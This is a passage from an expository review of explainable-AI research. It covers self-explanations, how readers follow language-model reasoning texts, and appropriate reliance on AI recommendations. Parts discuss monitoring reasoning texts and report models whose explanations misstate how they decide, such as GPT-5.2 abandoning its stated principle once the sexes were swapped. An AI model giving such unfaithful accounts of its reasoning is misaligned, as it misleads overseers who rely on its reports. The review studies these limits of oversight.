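| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changes an assumption ("If there were a president instead...") | 36% | 40% |
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key word | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |

In Hong and Roth's study, self-explanations didn't consistently help people predict a language model, although Hong and Roth say in their abstract that self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for people as well as for language models. People's accuracy fell for one kind of question and barely changed for two others. The published percentages fit 50 predictions of each kind in each phase, which would make the overall gain seven correct answers out of 350. (The overall figure also works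 out only if the 47% in the table should be 46%.) This difference could easily be due to chance, and Hong and Roth report no significance test. They also didn't control for the effect of seeing the questions twice. Elsewhere in the paper, they more fairly call the improvements "modest and uneven".

Participants also wrote down how they made each prediction, and their notes suggest why the average gain was so small. Explanations helped when they contained a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. One participant read that programs like the National School Lunch Program serve eligible students, and inferred that few students are guaranteed lunch at school.

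Other explanations were relevant but added nothing, because the follow-up question was almost the same as the original and people could predict the same answer without them. One person read that the National Zoo in Washington doesn't currently house harbor seals and took this as further support for a prediction they had already made.

Explanations also helped little when the follow-up question changed a condition. GPT-4 had answered that you couldn't replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. It explained that Oscars differ from pins in purpose, shape and weight, and that the game would damage them. The follow-up asked what would happen if someone modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of real pins. That removes one of the reasons and leaves the others, and the explanation doesn't show how much each one counted. On questions like this, people did worse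 than chance in both phases.

Finally, some explanations led people to abandon correct predictions. For example, after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic, because the detail readers noticed didn't determine the model's next answer.

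### Can people follow a model's reasoning text?

Since late 2024, many language models have written long reasoning texts before answering, and developers have proposed monitoring these texts for signs of trouble. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier steps in such a text led to which later ones. They used 30 texts in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solved grade-school math problems, and treated each sentence as a step.

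To find out whether an earlier step influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier step, kept everything else before the later step, and had the model write that later step again. If M(q, S) is the next sentence the model writes after question q and steps S, then step c influenced it when

M(q, S) differs in meaning from M(q, S without c).

The model always chose the most likely next word, so random variation couldn't change the result. Another language model rated how similar the two versions of the sentence were, and the researchers kept only the clear cases. They never deleted the step immediately before the target, because the model would have written that step again.

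Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about these texts. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences, one of which had influenced it. As a hint, participants saw how the target sentence would begin if the influential sentence were missing. They picked the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant got 48%. Participants did no better if they had a technical background, were familiar with reasoning texts, or spent longer on a question.

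Majority votes were not much better. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, and that answer was right 40% of the time. (The abstract gives 42%, but the results section gives 40%, or ten questions out of 25. No whole number of questions would come to 42%.)

The 29% average also combines very different scores for the two models. People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts, well above chance, but 20.9% on Qwen3's, below chance. They therefore understood something about how DeepSeek-R1's sentences depended on one another, but their reading of Qwen3's texts tended to lead them to the wrong step.

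One of the questions shows what readers were up against. James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the total distance. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." These are the four candidates:

- A: an opening remark that James is doing sprints.
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 meters.
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
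- D: a remark about first understanding the components.

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the number in the target sentence. With B deleted, the model could still get the 60 meters from the original problem, so it wrote much the same sentence. With C deleted, it instead began "So first, maybe I should find".

### Does deleting a sentence measure reasoning?

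C may have affected only the model's wording. Both models solved every problem in the study, so the model would presumably have multiplied the same three numbers with or without C. Levy and colleagues compared the next sentence, not the method or the final answer, so a deletion that only changed the order of the model's steps would count as a causal influence.

Some of their other examples support this objection. In a problem about buying glasses, the influential step was the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see". Without it, the model went straight to its conclusion at a point 17 steps later, where it had originally written "Wait, is that right?" first. Most people chose a step that calculated the discounted price. They were wrong about which deletion would change that later sentence, but they may have been right about how the model got its answer. Language models are also generally sensitive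 to small changes in wording. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) mentions evidence that adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can make a model less accurate.

Deletion can also miss steps that the model used. When the same fact appears twice, removing one copy may change nothing, even if the model used both. The restatement in the sprint problem could be an example.

But the objection doesn't explain all the errors. In a problem about sheep in three cities, the target sentence was "So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20." The influential step was that Seattle has 20 sheep, a real premise of the calculation. Most people chose the step saying that Charleston has four times as many. That was also a premise, but a careful reader could have noticed that the model repeated it just before the target, so deleting the first mention made no difference.

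Remarks like "let me break this down" are arguably part of the process too. They influence what the model writes next, and sometimes whether it checks its work, but readers tend to dismiss them as filler. Levy and colleagues see this as evidence that models use language by different rules than people do.

The experiment shows that people are bad at predicting which sentence in a reasoning text will alter the next one. It is weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model solved the problem, and it doesn't test whether reading the text would help them predict the model's answers to other problems. A further experiment could replace a sentence with a paraphrase and check whether the model's method changes as well as its next sentence. This would help separate the effects of reasoning from those of wording.

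### Comparing self-explanations with attributions

People might predict a model better from an attribution written out in words than from the model's own explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared the two, but used a language model, GPT-5 mini, in place of human readers. Three small models answered questions about short passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, first without an explanation of the earlier answer and then with one.

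An attribution method found the sentence or word that most influenced the answer, and a template turned it into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
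| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Reasoning text helped most, but the plain template containing the most influential sentence helped far more than a self-explanation written after the answer. Rewriting the attribution in more natural language removed most of its benefit. Hong and Roth conclude that the information in an explanation matters more than its fluency. This is plausible when the reader is a language model, but people might find the stilted template harder to use.

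Much of the benefit of reasoning text depended little on which model wrote it. Llama's reasoning text added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama, and 18.2 on average when it predicted the other two models. So about three-quarters of the gain came from information that would help predict any model reading the same passage. One reasoning text, for example, mentioned that the passage covered an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which helped GPT-5 mini correctly predict that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded.

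### The case for self-explanations

The most favorable evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Earlier researchers often tested faithfulness by planting a cue in the prompt that pushed the model toward a certain answer, then checking whether its explanation mentioned the cue. Newer models follow such cues less often, so these tests give researchers fewer cases to check.

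One study tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models read short descriptions and made yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave, or chose whom a car should hit. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to another real case from the same data, which differed from the first in one or two facts, both with and without the model's explanation of its first answer.

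Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Since predictors who already do well have less room to improve, Mayne and colleagues also report the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove 10 of the 30 points of error, a normalized gain of 33%. The models' scores ranged from 11% to 37%. By the same formula, the gain for the people who read GPT-4's explanations was 2.0 / 38.6, or about 5%. The tasks were different, so this is only a rough comparison.

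The choice of task probably helped, because every patient's description covers the same kinds of facts. So do the rows of a table, and Hase and Bansal's attributions seemed most useful on tables. In Mayne and colleagues' datasets, the normalized gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

In one of those dilemmas, a car could continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Someone who took the explanation as a commitment would have predicted that it would continue again, as all five predictor models did. Explanations from the larger models misled all five predictors in about 6% to 9% of cases, and explanations from the smallest did so in up to 15%.

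The results mostly suggest that the misleading explanations did not come from models hiding social biases. When models judged whether someone had a high income, for example, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly had trouble putting into words how they used the most relevant facts.

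Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model's self-explanations contain information about it that an outsider's explanations lack. They replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations helped predictors more in all five model families, which they take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the advantage was small. For the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with another model's. In every family, an outsider's explanation gave about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of the benefit came from a sensible account of why any model might give that answer.

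These results still count against discarding self-explanations altogether. Lack and colleagues recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for their reasons, partly because the reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer. If such explanations can still help someone predict the model, their unfaithfulness alone is not enough reason to discourage people from asking. But the concern about misplaced authority remains, because Mayne and colleagues measured only what other language models could learn from the explanations.

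### Can a language model replace the human reader?

In Chen and colleagues' trivia task, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another (0.49 compared with 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This is some evidence that GPT-4 can stand in for human annotators. But the task involved judging only what an explanation logically implied, and predicting a model's behavior also depends on the reader's own expectations about the model.

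In their first study, Hong and Roth had both people and language models read GPT-4's explanations. Across all the explanations they tested, accuracy rose by 2 percentage points for people, compared with about 15 for GPT-4.1 and about 30 for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Part of this difference comes from the scoring. The judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people always had to choose yes or no. Explanations made the judges guess more often, and that alone would raise their scores. The table shows GPT-4.1's average results when it read GPT-4's reasoning text. The last row estimates its results if it had guessed at random instead of declining.

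| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which it guessed | 64% | 81% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 54% | 70% |
| Correct, out of those it guessed | 84% | 86% |
| Correct, with coin tosses for the rest | 72% | 79% |

The 16-point gain shrinks to 2 points if we count only the questions the judge answered. That figure slightly understates the benefit of the explanations, because the judge stayed as accurate while attempting more questions, some of them presumably harder. The coin-toss estimate of about 7 points is the closest equivalent to what people had to do, and it is still more than three times the human gain. The judges were also poor at predicting individual people's answers. A judge and a person agreed on only about 60% of the questions they both answered, with or without explanations.

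Language models used as simulators can also underestimate how much explanations help. Those that Poché and colleagues tested made little use of the explanations, apparently because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier when they solved the task themselves.

Better explanations did not always lead to better predictions. One method explained the category "dentist" by contrasting it with words such as "scholarship" and "professor", while another linked it to "dentistry" and "teeth". Simulators scored 71% on average with either one. Telling them to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse. Explanations helped most when the task was hard, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance, perhaps because the simulators could no longer rely on their own answers.

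People, too, bypass explanations when they assume a machine will judge as they do. But people's answers differ from a language model's, so people and language models will go wrong on different questions. An explanation that might surprise a person is of little use to a judge that already makes the same mistakes as the model.

Mayne and colleagues' comparison guards against part of this problem, because predictors that ignored the explanations would have shown no gain. Their results are good evidence that self-explanations contain information about what a model will do. But in the one experiment discussed here that gave the same model's explanations to both people and language models, people benefited much less from them.

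## Do explanations help people know when to rely on a model?

People who use a model for their work usually see its output, so they need to decide whether to accept it but don't need to predict it. The apartment-price experiments showed that a person can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude toward a system, which researchers usually measure by asking people. Reliance is behavior. Here it means accepting outputs one at a time, rather than handing over whole tasks, as when Dreyfuss and Raux's participants divided math problems between people and an AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines overreliance as accepting a wrong output and underreliance as rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right outputs and correcting the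 wrong ones. Calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how likely the system is to be right, should make appropriate reliance easier. But someone can distrust a system and still accept its output because checking is too much work.

Suppose the bank's network now only recommends a decision on each loan, and an officer accepts or overrules it. Of 100 recommendations, 80 are right. The table compares the officer's decisions with and without explanations (the numbers are invented).

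| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 60 | 72 |
| Right recommendations rejected (underreliance) | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (overreliance) | 10 | 15 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 10 | 5 |
| Total accepted | 70 | 87 |
| Correct final decisions | 70 | 77 |

Explanations improve the officer's decisions, but not the officer's ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Without explanations, the officer accepts 75% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, the officer accepts 90% and 75%, so the gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to 15. The number of correct decisions rises only because the officer accepts more recommendations from a network that is usually right. Accepting all of them would lead to even more correct decisions, 80 in total.

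The result depends on how accurate the network is. If it is right a share a of the time, explanations with these effects change the number of correct decisions per 100 by

15a − 25(1 − a)

When the network is right 80% of the time (a = 0.8), this is a gain of 7. The gain falls to zero at 62.5% accuracy and becomes a loss of 5 at 50%. An experiment with a very accurate AI can therefore make explanations look helpful even if they only persuade people to accept its answers.

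### When people and the AI are about equally good

This problem affected much of the early evidence for explanations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions, and found that the AI alone would have done better than people using its help. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87%.

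Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the AI's accuracy to people's. They recruited 1,626 online workers, but many failed the screening questions, especially for the hardest task. Some classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, and others answered 20 logic questions like those used for admission to American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some workers had no help, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases, and for the logic questions it was a short argument written by a person. Workers earned a bonus if they got more than 90% of the reviews right, which they could not do by blindly following the AI.

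On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either people or the AI alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Also showing people the words the AI highlighted as an explanation made no significant difference, with accuracy at 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on the book reviews or the logic questions either.

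The averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that those mistakes were obvious to most people, who may then have learned to rely on the AI less.

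Highlights chosen by a person were not significantly more useful than the AI's own, which weakens the objection that the explanations were just poor. A stronger objection is that the comparison group already had a lot of help from the AI's confidence scores. In each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. Someone who double-checked only those would catch most of the errors, which left little for explanations to add. The experiment shows that explanations add little to a good confidence score, but it didn't test whether they help people who see a recommendation without one.

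### What the pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with an AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison, and the researchers suggest that the field should give explanations less attention.

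The evidence doesn't fully support that advice. Experiments with and without explanations also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The analysis also grouped all kinds of explanation together, which could hide the benefit of a useful kind.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one of the studies, an AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

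These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI, such as language models. AI agents searched for studies and extracted the data, and the researchers made small checks. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35).

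This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Explanations from language models may be more useful than the older kinds. But as the loan example shows, people can also do better than they would alone just by accepting more of an accurate AI's recommendations. The analysis was exploratory and didn't correct for the number of factors tested, and Vaccaro and colleagues say it doesn't establish causes.

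### Why people accept wrong answers

People may not read explanations closely enough to learn anything from them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people form a general impression of an AI's competence and rarely study each explanation. To test whether they could change this, they showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had few. A simulated AI made suggestions, but a quarter of the time it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

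Each suggestion came with a list of the ingredients the AI had recognized and figures on the carbohydrates and flavor of possible substitutes. Some people saw all this immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first, in which they had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice before seeing it. Another group had no AI. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient to remove.

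| | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Designs that made people think first | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Making people think first reduced overreliance, but on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Judging from the averages, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. People still got better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, because they became much more willing to reject wrong suggestions and only slightly more willing to reject right ones. Overall scores barely changed because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

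The study also shows why a trust rating is a poor substitute for measuring reliance. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to rate how much they trusted the AI's suggestions. When choosing which ingredient to remove, people who reported more trust accepted more of the wrong suggestions, but not significantly more of the right ones.

The explanations did contain a clue to the AI's mistakes. When the AI missed the bread, for instance, its list of ingredients would have left out bread. But to notice this, a person would have to look over the whole plate, which is most of the work of finding the right ingredient without help.

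Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they would gain. As a simplified example, suppose a right answer earns a worker 10 cents, the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and checking always reveals and fixes a mistake. Checking then earns an average of 2 cents more per question, so it is worthwhile only if the worker would accept less than that for the effort. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, checking earns an average of just 0.2 cents more. By this reasoning, people will check less as an AI improves, and a larger share of its remaining mistakes will get through.

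Five studies with 731 people tested the account. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were in pilot studies. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first study, 340 people worked on small, medium or large mazes, either with the AI's suggestion alone or with the path as well. The path made no notable difference to overreliance on small or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help on the medium ones. It reduced overreliance on the large mazes, which take much longer to solve than to check. Other studies in the series compared highlighted paths with written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which are harder to follow. Overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier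 to use. It also fell when the researchers paid people more for correct answers.

These results are good evidence that overreliance isn't inevitable. But a maze is an unusually favorable case, because the researchers made sure every wrong answer had a visible fault, such as a path through a wall. A list of feature scores for a refused loan contains no comparable sign that the decision is wrong.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

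*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) generalizes from cases like the maze, arguing that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. The paper compares this with a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose you have to color the points of a network with three colors so that no two linked points match. Finding a coloring may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each link once.

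On this view, it hardly matters whether the explanation is faithful. If an AI guessed the exit and a separate program drew the path, a valid path would still prove the exit right, and the person wouldn't need a mental model of the AI. An explanation can therefore help people rely on a model appropriately without helping them predict it, and the reverse is also possible.

How well the argument works depends on the task, as three cases show.

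If an AI says that a maze has a way out and highlights a path, a person can confirm the answer by following the path. If the path is faulty, the maze may still have another way out. And if the AI says that there is no way out, it has no path to show. So even with a maze, a person can easily verify only some answers.

Suppose a network reports a tumor on a lung scan, and a saliency map highlights a pale spot. The doctor now knows where to look, but still has to judge whether the spot is a tumor, which is what the network was supposed to do. Fok and Weld count medical tasks among those where explanations usually don't let people verify the model's answer. This may be too strict for experts. A radiologist who had overlooked the spot might recognize it immediately once the map highlighted it, but a student might not. Fok and Weld do say that verifiability is a matter of degree and depends partly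 on the person. If the network reports that the scan is clear, though, highlighting a region won't help, because the doctor would still have to search the rest.

Suppose a language model gives 1648 as the date of the Peace of Westphalia and shows a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia with that date. The reader can check the answer in seconds. If the model generated the quotation itself, the reader has to open the encyclopedia, because the quotation may be invented. A fluent paragraph about the Thirty Years' War with no source would give the reader nothing to check the date against.

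The loan decision is harder than any of these because nobody can check on the day whether an applicant will repay. The officer can only judge whether the network's reasons seem sensible, and that can mislead. An officer who saw that the network had counted applying late at night against someone might well overrule the refusal as absurd, even though late-night applicants had defaulted more often in the bank's records.

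Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did as well without the explanations. Two of the three come from Bansal and colleagues.

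The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already available, and those results may have influenced their decisions. The claim would be more convincing if people who didn't know the results had classified the explanations, or if researchers had used the claim to predict new results, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did with their mazes.

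At least one experiment outside the table doesn't fit well. Valerie Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to think aloud while using an AI's predictions on two tasks. Feature-based explanations didn't improve decisions and increased overreliance. Explanations based on similar examples led to better decisions than feature-based ones and helped people and the AI together outperform either alone, even though a similar example can't prove that a prediction is right.

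The study suggests that people use explanations for more than verifying the answer. They drew on intuitions about the right answer, about which features matter, and about the AI's limitations. An example that doesn't really resemble the new case might make someone suspect that the AI is unreliable on that case, even if they can't tell what the right answer is. If so, Fok and Weld are right that checking the answer is the most dependable way to achieve appropriate reliance, but wrong to treat it as the only way.

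### Does a better mental model lead to better oversight?

People can't check every output, so a good mental model might help them choose which ones to check. In the assembly-line game described earlier, players did better when they could learn which objects the AI misjudged. Rismani and colleagues cite similar evidence that drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control are better at overriding it when it does something unsafe than drivers who only know how to operate it.

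They expected the same of people using an AI writing assistant, but those who learned how the assistant worked left more errors in their letters. Everyone in the study noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes, so ignorance of the errors doesn't explain this. The mistakes were also easy to verify, since people can recognize a misspelled word without an explanation. In interviews, people in both groups said they chose suggestions that fit what they had written or sounded like them. They also had a time limit, so polishing every sentence may not have seemed worth the effort.

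Rismani and colleagues suggest that overtrust may explain the difference between the groups. Learning about the mechanism may have made the assistant seem more competent. The people who learned about the mechanism rated the assistant as easier to use, but that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of ratings compared. The two groups' letters were about equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

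A more basic limit of the experiment as a test of mental models is that the software chose at random which two of the five suggestions would contain an error. Even someone who understood the language model perfectly couldn't have known which suggestions to check. The study instead tested whether knowing how the model works makes people more careful, and it found no sign that it does.

People also have to judge how good their own mental model is. If they can tell when they don't understand a system, they can check its outputs more carefully. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a questionnaire to measure how predictable a system feels. People rate six statements, such as "The system behaves in a predictable manner", from 1 to 7.

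One experiment tested 200 people using a simple program that judged whether restaurant reviews were positive by adding up scores for the words. Everyone studied 20 examples, half of which the program had got wrong, and then predicted its output on new sentences. Some people saw explanations, either as shaded words or as bar charts of each word's importance. Other groups saw no explanations and used versions of the program with random variation added to the word scores.

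How predictable people found the program had almost no correlation with how well they predicted it (r = 0.05). Shading words made the program feel more predictable than showing the same information in bar charts, but it didn't improve people's predictions. The random variation made their predictions significantly worse, but they didn't report finding the program less predictable.

Schuff and colleagues nevertheless say that people who felt the program was more predictable predicted it more accurately. This relationship is moderate and appears only in a statistical model that also includes trust and several other factors. In the same model, people who trusted the program more predicted it less accurately. Trust and the feeling of predictability tended to rise together, so their opposite relationships with accuracy may have canceled out in the simple correlation.

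The program was far simpler than a deep network, which made it possible to give people faithful explanations. The result for trust makes sense if people who trusted the program expected it to be right. They would have predicted that it would label a bad review "negative", even after seeing it label "Wasn't good..." positive.

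## How should explanations be designed for the way people reason?

Designers have plenty of advice on how to explain AI systems, but researchers have tested only some of it with users, often testing several ideas at once. Each piece of advice is based on a claim about how people reason, and following it usually has a drawback.

### Choosing what to show

If people project their own judgment onto a machine, explanations should focus on where the machine departs from that judgment, because that is where people have the most to learn. The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues' picture experiments, in which saliency maps helped people predict a network's mistakes but made them slightly worse at predicting its correct answers. The researchers didn't select maps by how much they differed from people's expectations, so selecting explanations this way is still only a proposal. Designers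 would also need to find out what users expect, for instance by asking them to predict an output before seeing it.

The case for showing the direction of each feature's influence is stronger. Rawshan and colleagues found that people read signed scores more consistently than unsigned ones, though this benefit may disappear once the scores are no longer shown.

Jacovi and colleagues recommend giving causes together with a contrast case and letting people try their own contrast cases, so that nobody has to guess which comparison is meant. The researchers didn't test this with users, and trying out cases takes time.

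### Accuracy and completeness

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes between the soundness and the completeness of an explanation. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system, so describing a complicated model as if it were a simple one reduces soundness. It is complete to the extent that it covers the whole system, so listing only three of the ten features a model uses reduces completeness.

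They gave 17 people without a computer science background up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper. The system found listeners with similar tastes, picked artists those listeners liked, and then chose songs by the votes of 100 decision trees, each of which checks a series of facts about a song, such as its loudness. There were four versions of the explanation:

| Soundness and completeness | How it explained the choice of song | Similar listeners shown | System's confidence | Overview of the process |
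|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | Some of the real trees | 15 | yes | yes |
| Both medium | One tree imitating all 100 | 10 | yes | no |
| High soundness, low completeness | Some of the real trees | 5 | no | no |
| Low soundness, high completeness | A tree that checks one fact | 15 | yes | yes |

After each song, a researcher asked participants why the system had recommended it. The researchers scored each person's mental model by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones. They had expected the medium version of the explanation to do best, as a compromise between detail and simplicity, but most people who got it scored near the bottom. Three of the four highest scores came from people who got the fullest and most accurate version.

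Explanations that were sound but incomplete worked badly. People who saw the real trees asked questions or expressed uncertainty about twice as often as the others, and those who saw little else had some of the worst mental models. Oversimplified explanations reduced trust. One person whose explanations kept mentioning loudness said, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that". People given these explanations correctly judged them inaccurate, but also wrongly judged them incomplete.

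Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness, but with four or five people in each group, their study can at most suggest this. The scoring also put some groups at a disadvantage. Saying that the system followed a single path through a decision tree counted as an error, but the medium version showed roughly that, so people could lose points for believing their explanation. This is fair if the aim is to test whether people know how the system works, but it doesn't show whether those people would have predicted its recommendations any worse.

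Although the study was small, one result is useful to designers. Every participant assumed at some point that the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a sheet listing everything it used.

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tested principles based on this work in a larger experiment. Under these principles, explanations should be sound and complete without overwhelming people, and people should be able to correct the system by editing the explanation. Their program, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into folders for hockey and baseball. It started with ten sorted messages, and 77 people each had 30 minutes to make it as accurate as possible.

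The 37 people in the control group could teach the program only by putting messages in the right folder. The other 40 could also see which words had counted toward each topic and how the sizes of the folders affected the result. They could add words, remove them, change their weights and undo any change. Before adding a word, they could check how many messages contained it.

Everyone then read 12 short messages about swimming or tennis and wrote down which topic the program would choose and why. The researchers graded only the reasons, because people could guess the topic. The group with explanations scored 15.8 out of 24 and the control group 10.4.

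| Reason for the program's choice | Control group | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A word with an obvious link to the topic (out of 8) | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| A word with no obvious link (out of 8) | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| The sizes of the folders (out of 8) | 0.6 | 1.8 |

About three-quarters of the improvement came from words with no obvious link to the topic. We would expect this if explanations are most useful where a system departs from people's own judgment, since people can guess without an explanation that the word "hockey" counts toward the topic of hockey. However, the group with explanations could also see a chart of the important words during this test, and the control group couldn't, so some of the improvement may have come from reading the chart.

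The experiment also compared using all the principles with using none, so it can't show which ones helped. It found no sign that the explanations made the task feel like more work. Anderson and colleagues designed the explanations of their game-playing agent to be sound and complete in the same sense, and found that students described the agent better but were no better at predicting what it would do. The evidence for soundness and completeness therefore mostly concerns how well people can describe a system.

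### Showing decisive situations

Nobody can watch a self-driving car in every situation it might meet, but in most situations it hardly matters exactly what the car does. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose showing people only the situations where it does. Their networks learn by trial and error, and estimate how much reward each possible action will eventually bring. A situation is critical when

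expected reward of the best action − average expected reward of all actions > t

where t is a threshold the designer chooses. An empty highway falls below the threshold, and a car braking hard just ahead is well above it.

Huang and colleagues first tested how people react to such examples using Pong, a video game in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. They split 72 people into six groups. One group was told only that the program won 95% of its games, and the others saw made-up sets of critical situations with different faults. People's ratings of the program fell significantly when it made the wrong move in a critical situation, but not when the set left out a kind of situation that should have been critical or included one that shouldn't have been.

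The second experiment used two networks that steered a simulated car. The networks crashed about equally often, but the one with less training failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Sixty people saw both networks either in ten critical situations, in random situations, or driving for a minute. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only the people who had seen critical situations were significantly more inclined to take over from the less-trained network.

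That is good evidence that well-chosen examples can help people tell two systems apart. But these people were also less inclined than the others to take over from either network, including the one with gaps in its driving. Huang and colleagues count the extra trust as a benefit. Their main analysis combined seven situations, so it doesn't show whether people would take over in the situations where the worse network fails.

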